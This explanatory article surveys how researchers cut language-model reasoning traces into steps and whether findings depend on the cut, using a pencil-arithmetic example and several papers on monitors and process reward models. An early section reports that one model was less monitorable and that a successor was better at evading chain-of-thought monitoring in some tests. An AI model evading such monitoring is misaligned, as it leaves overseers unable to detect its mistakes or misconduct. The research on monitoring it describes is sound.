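# Cutting a model's chain of thought into steps, and whether the steps depend on wording

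## What is a chain of thought, and why cut it into steps?

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it gives its final answer. It may be three short sentences for an easy sum, or it can run to thousands of words for a competition mathematics problem, with false starts, checks and changes of plan. Researchers read traces to see how a model arrived at an answer, to catch its mistakes, and to look for signs of misconduct such as cheating on a test. Most of them cut a long trace into steps. A step is whatever stretch of text a given method treats as one unit of reasoning, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a numbered item.

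### How a model writes a trace

Take a small problem. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 30 pencils. How many remain? A model might write, as its working:

> "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96. 30 are sold. That leaves 66."

The model produces this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the problem and all the working so far, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the result. Every token therefore depends on all the tokens before it. If the model had written "86" instead of "96", the later sentences would start from 86 and the final answer would most likely be 56, though models sometimes correct such errors.

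Because of the randomness, the same opening can lead to different endings. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace up to any sentence as fixing a probability distribution over everything that may follow. Researchers can explore that distribution by resampling, which means having the model continue from a chosen point many times and counting the different outcomes.

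Chain of thought began as a way of prompting models. In the early 2020s, users found that models solved more problems when asked to work step by step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts how developers then started to train models on their own written reasoning, or traces, using those that had ended in the right answer. Today's reasoning models take the idea much further with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes long traces and receives a reward when a trace leads to a successful outcome. This reward depends on the outcome, not on whether the trace has tidy steps. Many models put tags around their working to separate it from the answer, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) notes, but within the tags only ordinary punctuation and layout divide the text. Traces can also be long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected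 20 traces from a mid-sized open model on hard mathematics problems, and the average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

The best argument that a chain of thought tells a reader something about how the model got its answer comes from the model's design. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the tokens the model writes. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any long enough series of dependent operations must pass through the chain of thought at some point, so the text serves as the model's working memory. They grant that this doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model stores there. They think people mostly can, for now, because models learn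 from human writing to use words much as people do.

A trace may still leave out some of the reasoning behind an answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its reasoning and actions could less reliably detect mistakes or misconduct. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that model as even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

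### What researchers want steps for

The simplest reason to cut a trace into steps is that a reader can then say where a problem is. A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace to look for errors or misconduct, and it isn't much help if it reports only that something is wrong somewhere in 144 sentences. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has several models judge the same trace and argue towards a consensus. It first inserts a numbered marker at each step, so that judges have to cite a specific step, which a person can then check. In one example, a judge cites step 3 of an olympiad solution, which claims that every root of a certain polynomial other than 1 has absolute value below 1. The claim fails in the simplest case, because *r*² + *r* − 2 factors as (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) and so has −2 as a root. Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this in a minute once they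 know which step to check.

Cutting a chain of thought into steps also lets a monitor check it while the model is still writing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that inspects each step as it appears and signals for the model to halt when it finds a fault. At best, it correctly located the fault in 87.11% of cases on a test set of 450 traces.

When a monitor cites the numbered step where it sees an error, its claim is easier to check, but someone still has to check it because it may be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave monitors 50 sound solutions to physics problems, together with a wrong answer that the instructions said was known to be right. The share of solutions in which the monitors reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error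 at a step in the middle of the working, where there was none.

Another use is to score partial work. A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution instead of only its answer. In the common form that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out, the score after step *t* is

*r*ₜ = σ(*f*(*x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)),

where *x* is the problem, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are the steps so far, *f* is the trained model, and σ squeezes its output into the range between 0 and 1. Cut at its full stops, the pencil solution gets three scores: one once the 96 is there, one after the sale and one after the 66. Developers use such scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, or as rewards in training, where a single verdict on a long trace gives the model little information about what it did well. The training data often consist of labels that people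 or programs have attached to individual steps, so somebody has to have made the cut before the training begins.

Cutting a chain of thought into steps can also save computation. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) tag each step by type and stop the model once the mix of steps shifts from building an answer to checking one. When they applied this rule to finished traces, it reduced the token count by 20 to 50% on standard benchmarks at comparable accuracy. The trade-off between tokens saved and accuracy was worse on harder problems.

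### Finding the first error

Much of the work on steps has the narrower aim of finding the first false step. A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since a model may remember the answer, guess it, or make two errors that cancel out. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models each write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 resulting traces, 24 reached the right answer through reasoning that contained a real error, so a monitor that checks only answers would pass them.

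They define the first error as the earliest step that asserts something false, whether it misstates the question, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports what the trace established earlier. A model can try an approach and drop it without making an error, as long as it asserts nothing false along the way. They chose the first false step over the step most responsible for the wrong answer because identifying the latter also requires a less reliable judgement about what caused what.

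Even so, readers often disagreed about where an argument first went wrong. In a pilot study, six annotators read 18 traces. Pairs of them agreed on whether a trace contained an error at a rate of 0.859, but on the exact step at a rate of only 0.434. In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two AI models. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance. Readers disagreed even though the models that wrote the traces had numbered the steps, so no reader had to decide where a step began.

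Errors are hard to locate partly because they can show up later than the step that introduced them. Suppose again that the pencil solution has 86 in place of 96. A careless checker may accept "so there are 86" and "30 are sold", then reject "That leaves 56", which follows correctly from the earlier steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how verifiers that check a trace block by block may first reject a block several blocks after the one that introduced the error. Explicit divisions seem to help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their own first error more accurately when they have written their working as a series of discrete thoughts than as continuous text, and that the advantage grows with model size. The answer key in that experiment came from three other models, so it includes any mistakes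 they made.

### Measuring which passage mattered

Researchers who want to explain a model's answer need to know which parts of the trace it depended on. A step may be sound and still have contributed nothing to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's contribution by resampling. They have the model finish the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and record how often it reaches its original final answer in each case. The difference between the two rates is the step's "advantage".

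Their leading example is a pair of self-checks from one long geometry solution. In one, the model checks whether it misread the problem setup, and in the other, whether it put point A at the wrong coordinates. The setup check did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, whereas the point A check uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, even though the two look equally important on the page. The method credits this effect to a step, defined as the text between two blank lines. If the model had left out one of those blank lines, the credit would have gone to a longer passage.

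Bogdan and colleagues work with sentences instead. They compare 100 continuations that keep a given sentence with 100 in which the model writes something else at that point. The replacement is often the same thought in other words, and swapping a sentence for its paraphrase shows little about whether the sentence mattered. So they keep only the replacements that differ in meaning, which they judge by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts mean similar things. Their method therefore depends on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which no rule for cutting text can settle.

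### Where a step ends, and when two steps are the same

That leaves two questions to keep apart. The boundary question asks where one step ends and the next begins. The identity question asks when two passages are the same step. The pencil problem raises both, once the solution exists in more than one wording:

- **(A)** "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96. 30 are sold. That leaves 66."
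- **(B)** "After 30 of the 96 pencils (12 boxes of 8) are sold, 66 are left."
- **(C)** "30 pencils are sold. There were 96, because 8 were held by each of 12 boxes. So 66 are left."

All three wordings contain the same arithmetic, 12 × 8 = 96 and then 96 − 30 = 66. Wording A has three sentences and wording B has one. Wording C also has three, but it reorders A and puts "boxes hold pencils" in the passive. Cutting at full stops therefore gives three steps for A and C but only one for B, while cutting at blank lines gives one step for each wording.

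Cutting the text into two steps, one for each operation, works in A, where a single cut after "96" separates the multiplication from the subtraction. In B, the multiplication sits in a bracket inside the clause about the sale, so no division into consecutive pieces will separate the two operations. C has the same problem, because the multiplication comes between the two halves of the subtraction.

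These differences affect how steps are scored and how errors are located. If all three wordings contain the same multiplication error, 86 instead of 96, and we cut them at full stops, the first false step is step 1 of 3 in A, the only step in B, and step 2 of 3 in C. A process reward model would score B once and A three times. A benchmark that measures how far into a trace the first error occurs would give a different result for each wording.

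Even if everyone accepts the full stop as the boundary, they can still disagree about whether two steps are the same. The first sentence of A and the second sentence of C both derive 96 from 12 boxes of 8, which is a good reason to call them the same step. But A gives the boxes first and ends with the number, while C states the number and then supports it. A model that writes token by token has to produce C's 96 before it writes out the factors, although it can read them in the problem. Whether that matters depends on whether "the same step" means that the content is the same, that the phrasing and order are the same, or that the model did the same thing in writing it. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people, over whether anything besides the words distinguishes one thought from another.

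Monitoring a model's reasoning also requires deciding when two steps count as the same. The real-time monitor of Wang and colleagues checks for several faults, including the "reasoning loop", in which a model keeps producing equivalent or nearly equivalent steps without getting any closer to a conclusion. In a loop, a later step repeats an earlier one, usually in slightly different words. Many readers would see the two self-checks in the geometry solution as a repetition, but a monitor that halted the model at the second would have stopped it just before it found its mistake.

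Either question can be answered without the other. Yeadon and colleagues set the boundaries by telling the models to number their steps, but this didn't establish whether a step in one solution matched a step in another. Two readers can also agree that A and B give the same solution without deciding how many steps it has. When a trace has no numbered steps, researchers have to choose a rule for dividing it. Belkhiter and colleagues call defining a step a non-trivial problem and observe that the choice has varied with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research.

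## How do researchers cut a reasoning trace into steps?

Some methods cut a reasoning trace at marks that are already in the text, such as blank lines or full stops. Others ask a language model where one step ends and the next begins, or look at how confident the model was in each word as it wrote. Wordings A and B of the pencil solution make the differences easy to see:

- **(A)** "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96. 30 are sold. That leaves 66."
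- **(B)** "After 30 of the 96 pencils (12 boxes of 8) are sold, 66 are left."

### Blank lines

The commonest rule is to cut wherever the model leaves a blank line, which in the raw text is two line breaks in a row. Belkhiter and colleagues, who follow it, give the general form. Choose a delimiter, find the positions *r*₁, *r*₂, … at which it occurs in the output *y*, and take step *i* to be the text between one occurrence and the next:

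*s*ᵢ = *y*[*r*ᵢ₋₁ : *r*ᵢ].

The start and end of the output count as positions too, so the steps cover the whole text.

Cutting by layout is older than today's reasoning models. According to Belkhiter and colleagues, its users include Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who created PRM800K (2023), a dataset in which human annotators judged individual steps of mathematics solutions. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues write in *STEPWISER* (2025) that the OpenAI team was the first to show that a process reward model can clearly beat a model trained only on final answers at picking the best of several solutions. Many later projects replaced the human labels with automatic ones but still cut by layout.

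Cutting at blank lines takes one line of code and no second model, and it works while the model is still writing the trace. It also works across models, because DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the GPT models all put blank lines between thoughts without being told to. Researchers who cut this way assume that a new paragraph means a new piece of reasoning.

The rule cuts long traces into many short steps. For one 14-billion-parameter model, Belkhiter and colleagues counted an average of 14 steps on grade-school word problems, 95 on competition problems and 469 on problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. The average step was shorter on the hardest set (28 tokens) than on the easiest (37).

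Pieces that short often don't hold a complete thought. Xiong and colleagues show a solution in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next. The first step gives a judge nothing to mark as right or wrong. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues add that a blank line can fall in the middle of a block of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. Splitting at blank lines can also produce steps that are too long, when a model separates its paragraphs with a single line break or rarely breaks lines at all.

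To fix this, Wang and colleagues cut only where the blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The line ending in "we have:" stays with its equation, because a colon doesn't qualify. But an equation that completes a thought without a full stop gets joined to the next paragraph. They treat the pattern as a stopgap until someone builds a dedicated segmentation model. They score their juries on benchmarks that come with their own step boundaries, so we can't tell from those scores whether the stricter pattern is any better.

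Another way to avoid tiny pieces is to fix their length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups the trace into steps of roughly equal token count and moves each boundary to the next line break, without defining what a step of reasoning is. Such crude cuts may be good enough for the paper's purpose, which is to penalise useless length during training. A step earns credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the highest level reached in any earlier step.

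Like the plain rule, the stricter rule treats A and B as one step each. If the model had put each sentence of A in its own paragraph, both rules would have split the same words into three steps.

### Sentences

Cutting at sentence ends removes the dependence on layout, but it assumes that each sentence is one step in the argument. Bogdan and colleagues cut traces this way to measure which sentences an answer depended on, and their sentences averaged about 29 tokens. The blank-line steps that Belkhiter and colleagues counted were similar in length. The two studies used different models and problems, but the similar lengths suggest that many paragraphs in a long trace contain only a sentence or so.

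Splitting a trace into sentences takes little computation, though the program needs exceptions for decimal points and abbreviations, and formulas often end without punctuation. Scoring or resampling the sentences afterwards takes much more, and the amount grows with each extra sentence. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations.

Belkhiter and colleagues object that sentences are too small a unit for complex problems, where one step of a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. Wording A has this problem on a small scale, since its middle sentence, "30 are sold", only repeats a fact from the question. A sentence can also be too large, as in B, where one sentence contains both operations.

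### Marker phrases

Some researchers instead cut at phrases like "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "Therefore", which are common in long traces. They assume that a step begins where the reasoning changes direction, and that such phrases mark the change.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, give one of the more careful versions. They wanted to train models to write shorter traces by discouraging redundant steps, and they suspected that many redundant steps were unneeded self-checks. Their rules therefore try to keep each self-check apart from the reasoning before it. They sort the phrases into three classes:

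- *Confusion phrases*, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Alternatively", signal a check or a change of approach.
- *Progression phrases*, such as "First,", "Next", "Now" and "Since", carry the current reasoning forward.
- *Summary phrases*, such as "So", "Therefore" and "Thus", draw together what came before.

A program scans the trace from left to right, trying the longest phrases first so that it treats "So, is" as a confusion phrase, because it opens a question, instead of matching only "So", which is a summary phrase. A confusion phrase starts a new step wherever it occurs. A progression or summary phrase starts one only after a blank line, because words like "We" and "So" are too common to mark a new step every time they appear.

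The program then merges any piece shorter than a minimum length with the text before or after it, depending on the piece's opening phrase. A short piece that opens with a confusion phrase joins the text after it, which keeps it separate from the reasoning it questions. One that opens with a summary phrase joins the text before it. One that opens with a progression phrase joins the text after it, unless a self-check comes next, in which case it joins the text before it.

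All this is string matching, so it runs quickly and needs no access to the model's internals. Most of the effort goes into compiling the list of phrases, which includes entries as specific as "I don't see any errors" and "Hmm, let me double-check". The phrases are in English and reflect the wording of particular models. The method misses a change of course that isn't marked by a listed phrase such as "Wait", and it adds an unnecessary boundary when "But" appears in the middle of a plain explanation.

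Nie and colleagues report that training their smaller model with these steps raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 61.8% and cut the average trace from 8,005 tokens to 3,114. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on steps, because an existing method that penalises the length of the whole trace reached 62.2% with 4,046 tokens. Compared with that method, training with steps made traces 23% shorter but slightly reduced accuracy.

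Under these rules, A and B are one step each, because the "so" in A doesn't follow a blank line and neither wording contains a confusion phrase. If the model had written "But 30 are sold" in A, the program would cut just before "But", and A would have two steps, one for the multiplication and one for the subtraction. Many readers would choose that division, but it depends entirely on a word that adds nothing to the arithmetic.

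### Headings the model is told to write

Researchers can instruct the model to mark its own steps, with headings such as "### Step 1" or a special tag between thoughts, so they don't have to guess where the boundaries are. A step is then whatever the model labels as one. Yeadon and colleagues did this with their physics solutions.

Headings add tokens to every trace, and Belkhiter and colleagues consider the approach unreliable. They argue that models have not been trained to place headings and that the extra instruction can itself cause mistakes. Each heading also becomes part of the text the model conditions on, so a trace with headings may differ from the one the model would have written without them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that a model locates its own errors better when its reasoning is divided into steps, which suggests that marking steps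 can affect more than a trace's appearance.

The method is also of little use for existing traces. A program that searches for "### Step 1" in a trace without headings finds no boundary and returns the whole text as one step. Researchers can discard such traces, but then they study only the models and problems for which the instruction worked. If they split those traces at blank lines instead, "step" means different things in different parts of the data.

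A and B have no headings, so each counts as one step. To get more steps this way, a researcher would have to ask the model to solve the problem again with headings, and the new solution might not match the wording of either.

### A second language model as segmenter

A capable language model can mark where each step ends in a finished trace. Unlike the methods described so far, this one uses the trace's content. It assumes that a step is a unit of meaning that a competent reader would recognise, whatever the layout.

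Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, used GPT-5.4 in this way to find out why their trained model wrote shorter traces than the original model. On AIME problems the two models took a similar number of steps, but the trained one used about 35% fewer tokens per step in its correct responses. Pardinas and colleagues conclude that training made each step more concise without making the reasoning shallower. That conclusion depends on GPT-5.4 having applied the same standard to both sets of traces. If GPT-5.4 tends to divide any solution to a given problem into about the same number of steps, regardless of the solution's length, the result would look much the same.

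Long traces take a lot of compute to segment, because the segmenter has to read the entire text and, if it returns the divided version in full, write it all out again. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues also object that the boundaries move when the same model segments the same trace again, and that the model may change the text while copying it. Changing the text is a serious fault in a tool for finding errors. If A contained the mistake "so there are 86" and the segmenter changed it to "so there are 96", a monitor could no longer find the error.

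When Xiong and colleagues use a large model to prepare training data, they test whether it has altered the text. They discard any segmentation whose pieces, when joined, don't reproduce the original exactly, including its line breaks. A program can check this by removing the tags and comparing the result with the original character by character.

Exact reassembly doesn't answer the other objection, because two runs can put the boundaries in different places and both reproduce the original text. It shows only that the segmenter left the words unchanged, not that its boundaries are sensible.

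A segmenter would probably cut A after "96", giving a multiplication step and a subtraction step. It would have to leave B whole, because no cut can separate the bracketed multiplication from the clause around it. It could get two steps from B only by rewriting it into something like A, which the reassembly test is meant to prevent.

### Teaching a model to divide its own reasoning

Xiong and colleagues go a step further and train the model that writes the solution to mark its own boundaries as it goes. Their complaint about blank lines is that the resulting pieces are neither complete nor self-contained, which makes them hard for a judge to evaluate. They want each piece, or "chunk", to be a complete logical move. They define this with three rules:

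- *Unified purpose*: a chunk serves a single objective, such as setting up an equation, carrying out a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
- *Logical cohesion*: its lines form one uninterrupted line of reasoning, and a new chunk starts as soon as the focus shifts.
- *Clear transition*: a new chunk must start when the work enters a new phase, for example when it turns from solving for a variable to verifying the answer, or when it breaks off for an explanatory aside.

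Xiong and colleagues had the smaller of their two models write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems, and kept up to four correct ones per problem. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then divided each of these solutions into steps eight times, following the rules. The researchers discarded the versions that broke the format or failed to reproduce the original, and fine-tuned the small model on the rest. It learned to write solutions with the tags already in place. They trained their other model, which has 7 billion parameters, in a similar way.

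Solutions had fewer chunks than blank-line steps, averaging 6.0 instead of 9.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.8 instead of 9.9 for the larger one. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed about the same, at 44.7% against 44.2% for the smaller model and 73.3% both times for the larger. The solutions became about 4 to 5% longer.

Having fewer pieces reduces the computation Xiong and colleagues need for labelling. They continue the solution 16 times from each chunk and record how often it ends in the correct answer. Labelling the larger model's chunks took about 14 days on eight high-end processors. Splitting at blank lines would have given the small model's training set about 5.5 million steps, instead of 3.5 million chunks.

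Xiong and colleagues tested whether chunks make better training data for a judge than steps split at blank lines. They scored the judges on ProcessBench, a benchmark where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. They used success rates to label chunks in two ways. The first marks a chunk as good if any continuation from it succeeds. The second marks it as good if the success rate after the chunk is still more than a set fraction of the rate before it. For judges trained with reinforcement learning, replacing blank-line steps with chunks raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1 with the first kind of label and from 31.0 to 36.2 with the second. For judges trained with ordinary supervised learning, the scores barely changed (27.5 to 27.2, and 23.9 to 24.1).

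Cutting traces into chunks helped only when the training used reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because chunks give a less noisy signal and reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noise. The paper's most striking comparison, a score of 61.9 against 39.7, is between two kinds of judge that both work on chunks, so it isn't evidence about segmentation.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on long traces. The solutions in these experiments had about ten steps separated by blank lines, while Xiong and colleagues note that most open reasoning models produce more than 150. They say they lacked the resources to try such models, but they expect chunking to help more there. The fine-tuning data contained only correct solutions, so it included no examples of how to divide reasoning that goes wrong. The method also divides only what the retrained model writes,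 so a finished trace from another system would still need a separate segmenter.

Even on the pencil problem, the three rules leave some room for judgement. B is one chunk on any reading, but A could be one chunk or two. The multiplication in A is a self-contained calculation, which suggests a cut after "96". However, "find how many pencils remain" is a single objective that covers all of A, which suggests keeping it whole.

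### Drops in the model's confidence

The remaining method ignores what the text looks like to a reader and uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, argue that the useful places to cut are those where the model was unsure how to go on, because that is where a solution can go right or wrong. For each token *s*ᵢ they take the probability that the model gave it, given the question *q* and everything written so far:

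*c*ᵢ = *p*(*s*ᵢ | *q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁).

They collect these values over many sampled solutions, set a threshold so that 2% of all tokens fall below it, and place a boundary at each of those tokens. The paper describes the unlikely token in one place as the possible start of a new step and in another as the last token of the old one, so it is unclear whether the cut comes before or after it. The 2% figure is based on a loose analogy to human thinking, not on a measurement of where language models make decisions. Liu and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the claim that deep thinking makes up about 2% of human thinking.

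The cuts fall in very different places from those made by a layout rule. In mathematics solutions from a Mistral model, only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens were line breaks. Formulas made up 3.85% of the text but contained 21% of the cuts, and another 29% fell at conjunctions. In computer code, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, mostly ones describing the plan for the next lines.

Belkhiter and colleagues complain that this kind of segmentation often splits steps between equations, and the share of cuts inside formulas partly supports them. Liu and colleagues would see those splits as an advantage, since errors often enter during a calculation. The disagreement is about what a step is for. A person checking a solution wants to see the whole equation, while a reward model may learn more from a score at the point where the reasoning model produces a number.

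There is less evidence that the exact positions matter. Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on steps cut at low-confidence tokens, then used each to choose the best of 64 solutions. One did about equally well whether it scored the solutions at low-confidence tokens or at five random positions (90.45% against 90.22%), and the other did slightly better at random positions (86.96% against 85.82%). The comparison changed only where the trained models scored solutions, so low-confidence cuts may still have helped in training. Building the training data took less than 70% of the resources needed for either of two rival reward models, but some of the saving came from other differences, such as running eight continuations per step where one rival ran 16.

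Researchers can also use a model's confidence to grade steps that have been cut by another method. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) cuts 8,000 responses at blank lines and ranks the steps by the average log-probability of their tokens. This ranking agreed well with a separate process reward model's ranking, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a common measure of ranking quality, although even a random order can score well above zero on that measure.

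The method requires the probability of every token, which many commercial systems don't provide for their reasoning. A researcher could run the text through an open model and use its probabilities instead, but the boundaries would then reflect the second model's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues found that the cuts were distributed differently in the two models they examined, with 5% falling on punctuation in the Mistral model's solutions and 15% in those of a Llama model.

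For the same reason, the words alone don't show where A and B would divide. With a threshold at 2% of tokens, a text of about 25 tokens gets half a cut on average, so either could easily stay whole. A cut might fall at "96" if the model's confidence in the product was low, or at "so" if its confidence in the product was high but "which makes" was about as likely as "so". Low confidence shows that several continuations were plausible, and some of them may differ only in wording.

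### The methods compared

In the table, "model internals" means anything beyond the text that the model outputs.

| Method | Signal used | Needs model internals? | Dependence on surface form | Steps in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | Two line breaks in a row, in some versions only after end punctuation | No | Very high: new line breaks alone change the steps | 1 and 1 |
| Sentences | End punctuation | No | High: joining two sentences removes a step | 3 and 1 |
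| Marker phrases | A list of phrases, combined with blank lines | No | High: a single "But" can add a step | 1 and 1 |
| Requested headings | Labels that the model writes on instruction | No | Very high: without labels there are no cuts | 1 and 1 as they stand |
| Second model as segmenter | Another model's reading of the content | No | Lower, but the order and nesting of clauses limit where it can cut | Probably 2 and 1 |
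| Self-segmentation (StepWiser) | Tags that the model has learned to write | Not to read the tags, but the training needs access to the weights | Lower, with the same limit | 1 or 2, and 1 |
| Confidence drops (AdaptiveStep) | Probability of each token the model chose | Yes, token probabilities | Considerable: an unexpected choice of word can cause a cut | Unknown without the probabilities |

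## Do different ways of cutting lead to different findings?

Whether cutting a trace in different places changes a finding depends on what researchers measure. The claim that a model rarely corrects its final answer doesn't involve steps, so no choice of boundaries can change it. But a claim that a third of a model's steps are self-checks depends heavily on what counts as one step. To compare two ways of cutting, researchers can measure how closely the boundaries match or check whether a result stays the same when the boundaries move.

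### Measuring how closely two cuts match

Suppose a trace has ten sentences. One method cuts after sentences 2, 5 and 8, and another cuts after 2, 4 and 8. They share two boundaries, and the third differs by one sentence.

Boundary F1 counts only exact matches. Precision (*P*) is the share of the second method's boundaries that the first method also has, and recall (*R*) is the share of the first method's boundaries that the second also has. Both are 2/3 here, so

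F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 0.67,

where 1 means that the boundaries are identical and 0 means that none match.

This score treats a near miss like any other miss. If the second method had cut after sentence 7 instead of 4, F1 would still be 0.67. If it had left out the middle boundary, F1 would rise to 0.80, because both of its remaining boundaries would match.

Two boundaries that nearly match should get partial credit. A sentence such as "That settles the even case, so now take *n* odd" closes one step and opens the next, so careful readers could put it in either. A small mismatch also often does little harm in practice. If a monitor flags the wrong step but the error is in the next sentence, the person checking will probably still find it.

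WindowDiff, which Lev Pevzner and Marti Hearst proposed in 2002 for dividing documents by topic, takes distance into account. It slides a window of fixed width *k* along the text and compares how many boundaries each method places inside it:

WindowDiff = (number of windows where the counts differ) / (*N* − *k*),

where *N* is the number of sentences. It measures error, so 0 is perfect. Ten sentences have nine gaps between them, and a window of 2 covers two neighbouring gaps at a time, which makes eight windows. Only the second method has a boundary in the gaps after sentences 3 and 4, and only the first has one in the gaps after 5 and 6. In the other six windows the counts are equal, so WindowDiff is 2/8 = 0.25. If the second method had cut after sentence 7 instead of 4, the score would double to 0.50.

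The window's width affects the result. With a window of 2, the penalty for leaving out the middle boundary is the same as for misplacing it by one sentence, but with a window of 3 the penalty is larger for leaving it out (3/7) than for misplacing it (2/7).

Psychologists have long had a similar difficulty with think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking while they solve a problem. Researchers cut the transcript into segments and give each a code, such as "plans" or "checks". Typically, two coders work independently on the same sample. Careful researchers report agreement on the boundaries separately from agreement on the codes, since they can compare codes only for segments that both coders marked.

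A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. In the ten-sentence example, the two methods agree about seven of the nine gaps (78%). That sounds good, but two methods that each placed three boundaries at random would agree about 56% of the gaps, mostly because both would leave them uncut. Kappa is therefore only 0.50.

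### Paragraphs or sentences

None of these measures shows whether a disagreement affects a result. A more direct test is to cut the same traces in two ways and repeat the analysis. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They cut long traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, at blank lines and labelled each step with one or more of 17 "mental processes", such as deductive reasoning, hypothesis generation and self-monitoring. Of these steps, 82.2% had one label, about 16% had two and about 2% had more.

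Cutting 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences instead raised the share of units with a single label from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The rise in single-label units is partly automatic, because a shorter piece of text is less likely to contain a second process, so it doesn't show that sentences are the more natural unit.

The share of deductive reasoning also rose by 6.15%, while that of "information organisation", in which the model restates or rearranges earlier results, fell by 3.34%. The other shares changed less. Chen and colleagues expected this pattern, because cutting by sentence breaks up long derivations, while information organisation often takes a whole paragraph.

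The way a trace is cut can strongly affect the findings. For example, a trace might contain a six-sentence derivation in one paragraph, followed by three one-sentence self-checks, each in its own paragraph. Self-checks make up three of the four paragraphs (75%) but only three of the nine sentences (33%). Both figures are correct, but they would give readers very different ideas of how the model works.

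The shifts in the study were much smaller than that, but some of its findings are small too. One of its main findings is that information organisation is a little over 4 percentage points more common in traces that reach the right answer. If the 3.34% is also in percentage points, as seems likely, changing how the traces were cut moved the overall share by almost as much as the difference between right and wrong traces.

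That doesn't refute the finding, because cutting by sentence may lower the share by the same amount in both groups. Chen and colleagues say that the main patterns stay broadly consistent, but their figures for this check combine all 100 traces. Comparing right and wrong traces again would need a larger sample, because only about 9% of traces in the full mathematics collection ended in a wrong answer, and a random 100 would contain about nine such traces.

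Another of their findings does not have this problem. They looked at what happens when a model double-checks an answer it has reached. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, and all five were changes of format. QwQ, another open model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. These counts compare the answer before the check with the answer after it, so they would be the same whether the check was cut into one step or twenty.

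### Agreement with another model's cuts

In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of cutting the same traces into steps. They wanted to turn each trace into a graph that shows which steps depend on which. Their parser cuts at phrases such as "However" and "Therefore" and merges any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next one. They ran it on 545 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model answering graduate-level science questions, and had GPT-5 Mini segment the same traces as a reference.

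The parser matched the reference on 91.5% of its steps. Nearly all the errors were missed splits (8.4% of steps), where the parser kept together what GPT-5 Mini had divided. Unnecessary splits made up less than 0.1% of steps. Traces averaged 62.1 steps, so if the reference is correct, about five steps per trace should have been split into two or more.

The errors were also uneven across traces. In 79.3% of traces, the parser got at most 5% of the steps wrong. If all traces had the same number of steps, the remaining fifth would need an average error rate above 20% to produce the overall figure. This is probably acceptable when averaging over hundreds of traces, but someone who wants to explain one particular trace may have picked one with many errors.

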